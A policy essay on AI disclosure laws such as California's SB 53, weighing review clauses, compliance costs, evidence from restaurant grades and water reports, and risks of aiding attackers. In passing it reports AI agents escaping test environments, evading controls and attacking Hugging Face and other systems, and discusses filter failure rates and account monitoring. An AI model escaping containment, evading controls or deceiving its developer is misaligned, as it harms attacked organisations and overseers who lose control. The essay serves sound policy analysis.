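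The legislature should then predict results that will appear within a few years and often enough to be counted. It might predict that, three years after publication begins, state testers will get past filters half as often as before. It should also say in advance which results would be evidence against the rule. Otherwise supporters can treat alarming results as proof that the rule was needed and reassuring ones as proof that it worked. Phasing the rule in, as the NASD did with TRACE, would give officials something to compare the results with.

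The law should also set a review date and appoint a reviewer who can read the unredacted records, which the reviewers of commercial spaceflight couldn't do. A date alone isn't enough, as Congress's repeated extensions for spaceflight show. The duty to publish could lapse unless legislators vote to renew it and explain what they have learned.

"Learned" also needs a definition, and a reasonable one is that someone made a different decision because of the disclosed information. For example, a hospital might have chosen another model, or a developer might have repaired a filter. Reassuring results can count if they persuade legislators to drop a safeguard they would otherwise have imposed. But developers who dislike the rule could file vague summaries and then call the rule useless, so the reviewer should compare the summaries with the underlying tests. If the tests contain useful results the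 summaries omit, legislators should tighten the summary format before considering repeal.

California has adopted only some of this discipline. SB 53 calls for yearly recommendations on updating its definitions, starting in 2027, but its disclosure duties have no expiry date. The expert panel has meanwhile proposed much stronger measures. According to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), the state would set baseline safety standards and have the power to order an emergency shutdown and to cap the use of AI to design its successors.

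Some critics of disclosure rules predicted this escalation. Casper and colleagues reply that a process rule leads to a substantive one only if the information it produces persuades policymakers. When the panel's proposals reach legislators, they can test that claim by asking which findings from SB 53's reports support each proposal. Random Lengths News links the proposals to dozens of incidents in which models escaped their test environments. If officials learned of those incidents from the press or from companies' voluntary statements, the incidents may justify stronger rules, but they don't show that SB 53 is producing evidence.

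Repealing a rule because nothing has been learned from it would make less sense for confidential incident reports. A report that a model has broken into a hospital's network is useful because it lets the authorities warn other hospitals that day. A year without such reports would not be a reason to abolish the reporting duty, as long as officials had checked that developers weren't failing to file them.

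## Whether disclosure corrects the failure, and what it costs

Suppose officials prove that buyers can't tell a reliable biology filter from an unreliable one. A new law makes every developer publish its filter's failure rate, but no buyer reads the figures and no developer changes its filter. The market failure remains, and companies have spent money on the reports. Chilson and Rinehart therefore hold that officials must show both that a market failure exists and that the remedy would reduce it by enough to cover the remedy's costs.

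### From a test result to a safer model

Disclosure usually has to work through five steps:

1. The developer produces the information by running a demanding test.
2. It reports the result accurately.
3. A reader understands the report.
4. The reader makes a different choice because of it.
5. The developer changes its conduct in response.

If each step worked four times in five, independently of the others, the whole chain would work only about one time in three.

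Some benefits of disclosure require fewer steps. A hospital that switches to a safer model is better off even if the developer of its old model does nothing. A developer may also repair a filter before publishing its test results, to avoid embarrassment. But people who have no dealings with the developer, such as a water utility's customers, depend mostly on the fifth step.

### Restaurants, food labels and drinking water

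The best-known success story comes from Los Angeles County, which in 1998 began giving restaurants hygiene grades to display at the door. Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie reported in 2003 that inspection scores rose by about 5% and hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell by 20%. They also found that revenue rose by nearly 6% at restaurants with an A and fell by about 1% at those with a C. Diners could easily understand and act on the grades, since reading a letter takes no training and they could walk to another restaurant.

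Later research undermined the hospital figure. Daniel Ho and two co-authors pointed out in 2019 that California's largest salmonella outbreak had hit the south of the state before the grades began, so illness would have fallen afterwards anyway. They found the same apparent improvement in neighbouring counties that hadn't changed their grading. Customers and restaurants may still have responded to the grades, but it is now doubtful that the grades kept people out of hospital. Ho had also found that nearly every restaurant in San Diego got an A, which made the grade almost useless for choosing between them. AI developers' statements that their models fall below danger thresholds the developers set themselves could become just as uninformative.

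Labels sometimes change producers' behaviour more than customers'. In 2019, Siyi Shangguan and colleagues combined 60 studies of food labelling and estimated that labels cut the calories people consumed by 6.6% and the artificial trans fat in companies' products by 64%. Only a few of the studies measured what producers did, and some cities restricted trans fat in the same period.

In Massachusetts, Lori Bennear and Sheila Olmstead studied water utilities whose customers couldn't switch supplier. Larger utilities had to mail customers a yearly report on water quality, and they committed 30% to 44% fewer violations as a result. Complaints and local politics presumably put pressure on the utilities in place of competition. This is encouraging for AI, where many of the people at risk can't switch either, though they may not know which company to complain to, as the water customers did.

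Law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argue in *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014) that most disclosure mandates fail. Mandates work only if lawmakers pick the right information, companies present it well, and readers want it and know how to use it. People also face so many disclosures that they ignore nearly all of them. Yannis Bakos and colleagues tracked visitors to 90 software companies' websites and found that only one or two shoppers in a thousand opened the licence agreement.

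Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil were more hopeful after studying eighteen disclosure policies for their book *Full Disclosure* (2007). They too found many failures, which Shen and colleagues attribute in their summary to poor information and loopholes. The policies that worked gave people facts they could use in decisions they were already making, and companies noticed when those decisions changed. America's colour-coded terrorism alerts failed because they gave a threat level but no advice on how to respond. They counted restaurant grades among the successes, partly because of the hospital figures that Ho later disputed.

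In her essay on AI, Graham warns that disclosure can take years or decades to make products safer. She would judge a rule by whether the information disclosed becomes broader, more accurate and more widely used over time. That test is fairer to a new law than asking whether it has already prevented accidents, but it requires someone to track those changes.

### Where the chain is weak for AI

Ben-Shahar and Schneider's objection that people don't read disclosures applies less to a frontier AI law than to a software licence, because a bank's security team will read documents that shoppers skip. The other steps needed for disclosure to correct the failure are harder.

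Sometimes a developer can't produce the information at all, such as the chance that its model will contribute to a biological attack. Guha and colleagues warn that disclosure rules may require such information, and that agencies often lack the expertise to decide what to ask for or to check the answers.

In California, the weakest step is ensuring that disclosures are accurate. Americans for Responsible Innovation, in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), objected that the law includes no systematic way to verify compliance, so the state has to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and its attorney general's suspicions. The group campaigns for stronger rules, but Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, who view the law more favourably, also want California to build its capacity to evaluate models. New York's act doesn't protect whistleblowers at all, according to Davis Wright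 Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), so they are a less dependable source there.

Shen and colleagues call this second weakness an "enforcement gap" in their discussion of training data disclosures, which outsiders can hardly check. A model may have learned from a book without reproducing it, so failing to extract the text is weak evidence that the book wasn't used. Safety results are easier to verify, because a state tester with access to the model could repeat the attack and compare the failure rates. The comparison would need to allow for differences that don't come from misreporting. US food regulators, for example, accept a label if a laboratory finds up to 20% more calories than it states, but there is no such convention for a biology filter.

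A third weakness in their account is the "impact gap" between what companies disclose and what they change. Guha and colleagues go further and ask whether a rule aims at the right target. If an attacker's main obstacles are a laboratory and raw materials, controlling those might reduce the danger more than any rule about chatbots. An attacker who reads that one model has a strong filter can also switch to a model without one. This is a serious objection to justifying SB 53 by biological attacks alone. It matters less for cyberattacks, since an AI agent that breaks into a network needs no laboratory.

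When developers report confidentially, the reader is an official who can see unredacted results and ask questions. That improves the third step, but the fourth then depends on one office, and the report has no further effect if that office files it without acting.

### SB 53's first year

The law has affected what developers write. Anthropic published a compliance framework for it in December 2025. In May 2026 OpenAI released a governance framework designed to fit all three state laws, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* (2026). An outsider can't tell from either document whether the company now tests its models more rigorously than before.

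The public knows even less about what developers have filed with the state. California's Office of Emergency Services doesn't have to publish its first anonymised account of incident reports until 2027. In Illinois, a report to the legislature is due by January 2029, according to Mondaq's *Illinois SB 315*.

In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, made the first prominent allegation of a breach. OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, which it treated as a high cybersecurity risk. The group claimed that OpenAI's published framework required extra safeguards for such a model and that the company hadn't applied them. OpenAI said it had complied and that the framework's wording was ambiguous. No penalty appears to have followed. Disclosure helped here by letting outsiders compare OpenAI's commitments with its release, but companies write their own frameworks and can word them vaguely.

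On November 16, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. His office called the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had tested dangerous models in a flawed environment (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). Bonta relies on California's older laws against unfair competition and public nuisance, and news accounts mention no claim under SB 53. No court has ruled on the allegations.

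International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that OpenAI told Bonta's office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. His office had subpoenaed the company in October. The complaint seeks $2,500 per violation from each defendant, so if 80 incidents counted as one violation each, each defendant would owe $200,000. The state also wants OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them, which could matter far more than the penalty.

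Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) quotes the complaint, which says that nobody knows the true extent of the violations because of OpenAI's "lack of transparency". OpenAI answers that it has published detailed technical and independent reports since July. If California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, is right, he still did not know the extent of the violations after more than ten months of mandatory disclosure. One possible reason is that SB 53 defines a reportable incident narrowly. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so it may have been reportable only if the agents' evasion of controls counted as deceiving their developer.

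Europe has had a similar problem. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a shared software library, to the AI Office. OpenAI hasn't said whether it reported a June breach of an Australian government health portal. The institute thinks legal uncertainty about what companies must report may be partly to blame. Outsiders usually can't tell whether a confidential report is missing, though they can notice a missing public summary.

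Early assessments of SB 53 mostly judge its design. In January, Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) compared the text with ten principles of governance and called the regime "foundational but limited". Two organisations that usually favour markets over regulation were more favourable. Soon after Newsom signed the law, the Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* praised its narrow scope and predicted that it would give the state the data it needs. In October, the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) called mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

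Singer, Ziosi and colleagues called SB 53 a "critical first step" in November. They want the state to get fuller information on serious incidents and to prepare for AI systems that automate AI research. According to their report, California still has to decide, after a year, how detailed companies' frameworks should be and how to sort incident reports. Newsom said his own law "does a little, not enough".

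None of these judgements is based on a measured fall in risk, and no published research appears to attribute a specific fix to the law. This record doesn't prove that SB 53 has failed, but it gives supporters little evidence for the fifth step.

### What compliance costs, and who pays

There seems to be no official estimate of what SB 53 costs developers, so this example uses invented figures. Suppose a company needs twenty people, at $500,000 each per year, to write frameworks, summaries and quarterly reports. The total of $10 million a year would be 2% of revenue for a developer at the $500 million threshold and 0.05% for one with $20 billion. If a newcomer with $50 million in revenue had to pay the same amount, it would spend 20% of its revenue.

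The revenue threshold spares newcomers, but revenue is a poor guide to danger. Investors valued Safe Superintelligence, a company founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist, at $32 billion in 2025, although it had not sold a product. It could easily afford to comply but would escape the heavier duties. The computing threshold, by contrast, will probably cover many unremarkable models. Analysts cited by Mondaq expect about 30 models to exceed 10²⁶ operations by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, when many of them will probably no longer stand out. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) describes how a broad definition burdens fairly harmless models while a narrow one misses risky ones.

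Customers may also demand paperwork that the law doesn't require. National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* (2026) predicts that the Illinois act will reshape contracts and the checks that companies run on their suppliers. If a hospital is used to seeing an audit summary from OpenAI, it may ask a start-up for one too. Law firms have a reason to stress such effects because they sell compliance advice, but the logic is sound. Such requests are also how the rule is supposed to work, since customers who ask for test results become better informed.

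Confidential reports save developers the cost of preparing a public version, but they duplicate work because California, New York and Illinois each ask for one every quarter or on an agreed schedule. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) suggests that states share confidential reports through a secure platform that financial regulators already use. If states also agreed on one format, each developer could write one report instead of three.

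### Help for attackers

How much a published weakness helps an attacker depends on whether the attacker gets more than one try. In 2001, Swire's *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* compared a secret defence to a pit covered with leaves. The first trespasser falls in, but others hear about the pit and walk around it. People who attack software can try repeatedly and share what they learn, so Swire concluded that openness is right more often in computer security than in physical security. He made an exception for surveillance, because a burglar can pass a hidden camera many times without learning where it is.

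Suppose a biology filter fails 3% of the time. If the developer doesn't watch for suspicious accounts, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once, and would learn almost nothing new from the published failure rate. If the developer instead blocks an account after five suspicious requests, the attacker's chance falls to 14%. A published example of a request that works would then be very valuable to the attacker, as would a description of what triggers the block. A developer can therefore usually publish failure rates safely, but should keep the successful requests and the details of its monitoring secret.

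The comparison with software fails in two ways. A company can repair a program after an attack, but it can't take back instructions for making a pathogen. And attackers can find the least reliable filter from the same figures that hospitals use to find the most reliable one. Security researchers commonly give a company 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish it. A disclosure law could similarly require developers to report a bad test result to the state immediately and to the public after the repair.

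Permanent secrecy also has risks. Swire argued that government agencies tend to hide more than they should because they face no competition. He also criticised a bill proposed at the time that would have exempted reports of computer security problems from freedom-of-information law, because suppliers of weak products might have had too little reason to improve them. The same criticism could be made of New York's exemption for reports from AI developers.

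### False reassurance

A reader may take a published summary as proof that a model is safe, or assume that California has checked it. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore found a related effect in a 2005 experiment. Participants estimated the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers, some of whom earned more when the estimates were high. When those advisers had to disclose this, they exaggerated more, and the participants ended up worse off because they didn't discount the advice enough. Professional buyers are probably harder to mislead, and a safety summary differs from a disclosure of bias, but the experiment shows that more information can do harm.

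An inexpensive precaution would be to state on every summary that no government has certified the model, like the warning that commercial spaceflight companies must give their passengers. Confidential reporting avoids misleading customers with a summary, but it could still make the public think that the office receiving the reports is also preventing accidents.

### Reports tied to releases

Because SB 53 requires the public summary by the day of release, developers have to write it when they are busiest. A safety team that finds an odd result two weeks before a launch has to choose between investigating it properly and finishing on time. A company can also postpone disclosure by keeping a model for its own use.

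If a developer finishes a model in January, uses it internally and releases it in July, the public reads about the tests six months after the model began to pose a risk. According to Narayan, most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on an unreleased research model of this kind.

California's other requirements partly avoid the problem because none of them has to wait for a launch. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* describes the yearly framework updates, quarterly summaries to regulators and incident reports as a continuous feedback loop. But the quarterly summaries are confidential, so the public still sees results only at release.

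Moving the public reports to a fixed schedule would reduce the rush and cover models that stay inside the company. But a customer who buys a new model in its first week could wait up to three months for the report. A legislature could require a short statement of the main results at release and the full account of the methods a month later. For internal models, it could start with the confidential quarterly report and require a public summary after a delay, so that rivals learn less about what the company is building.
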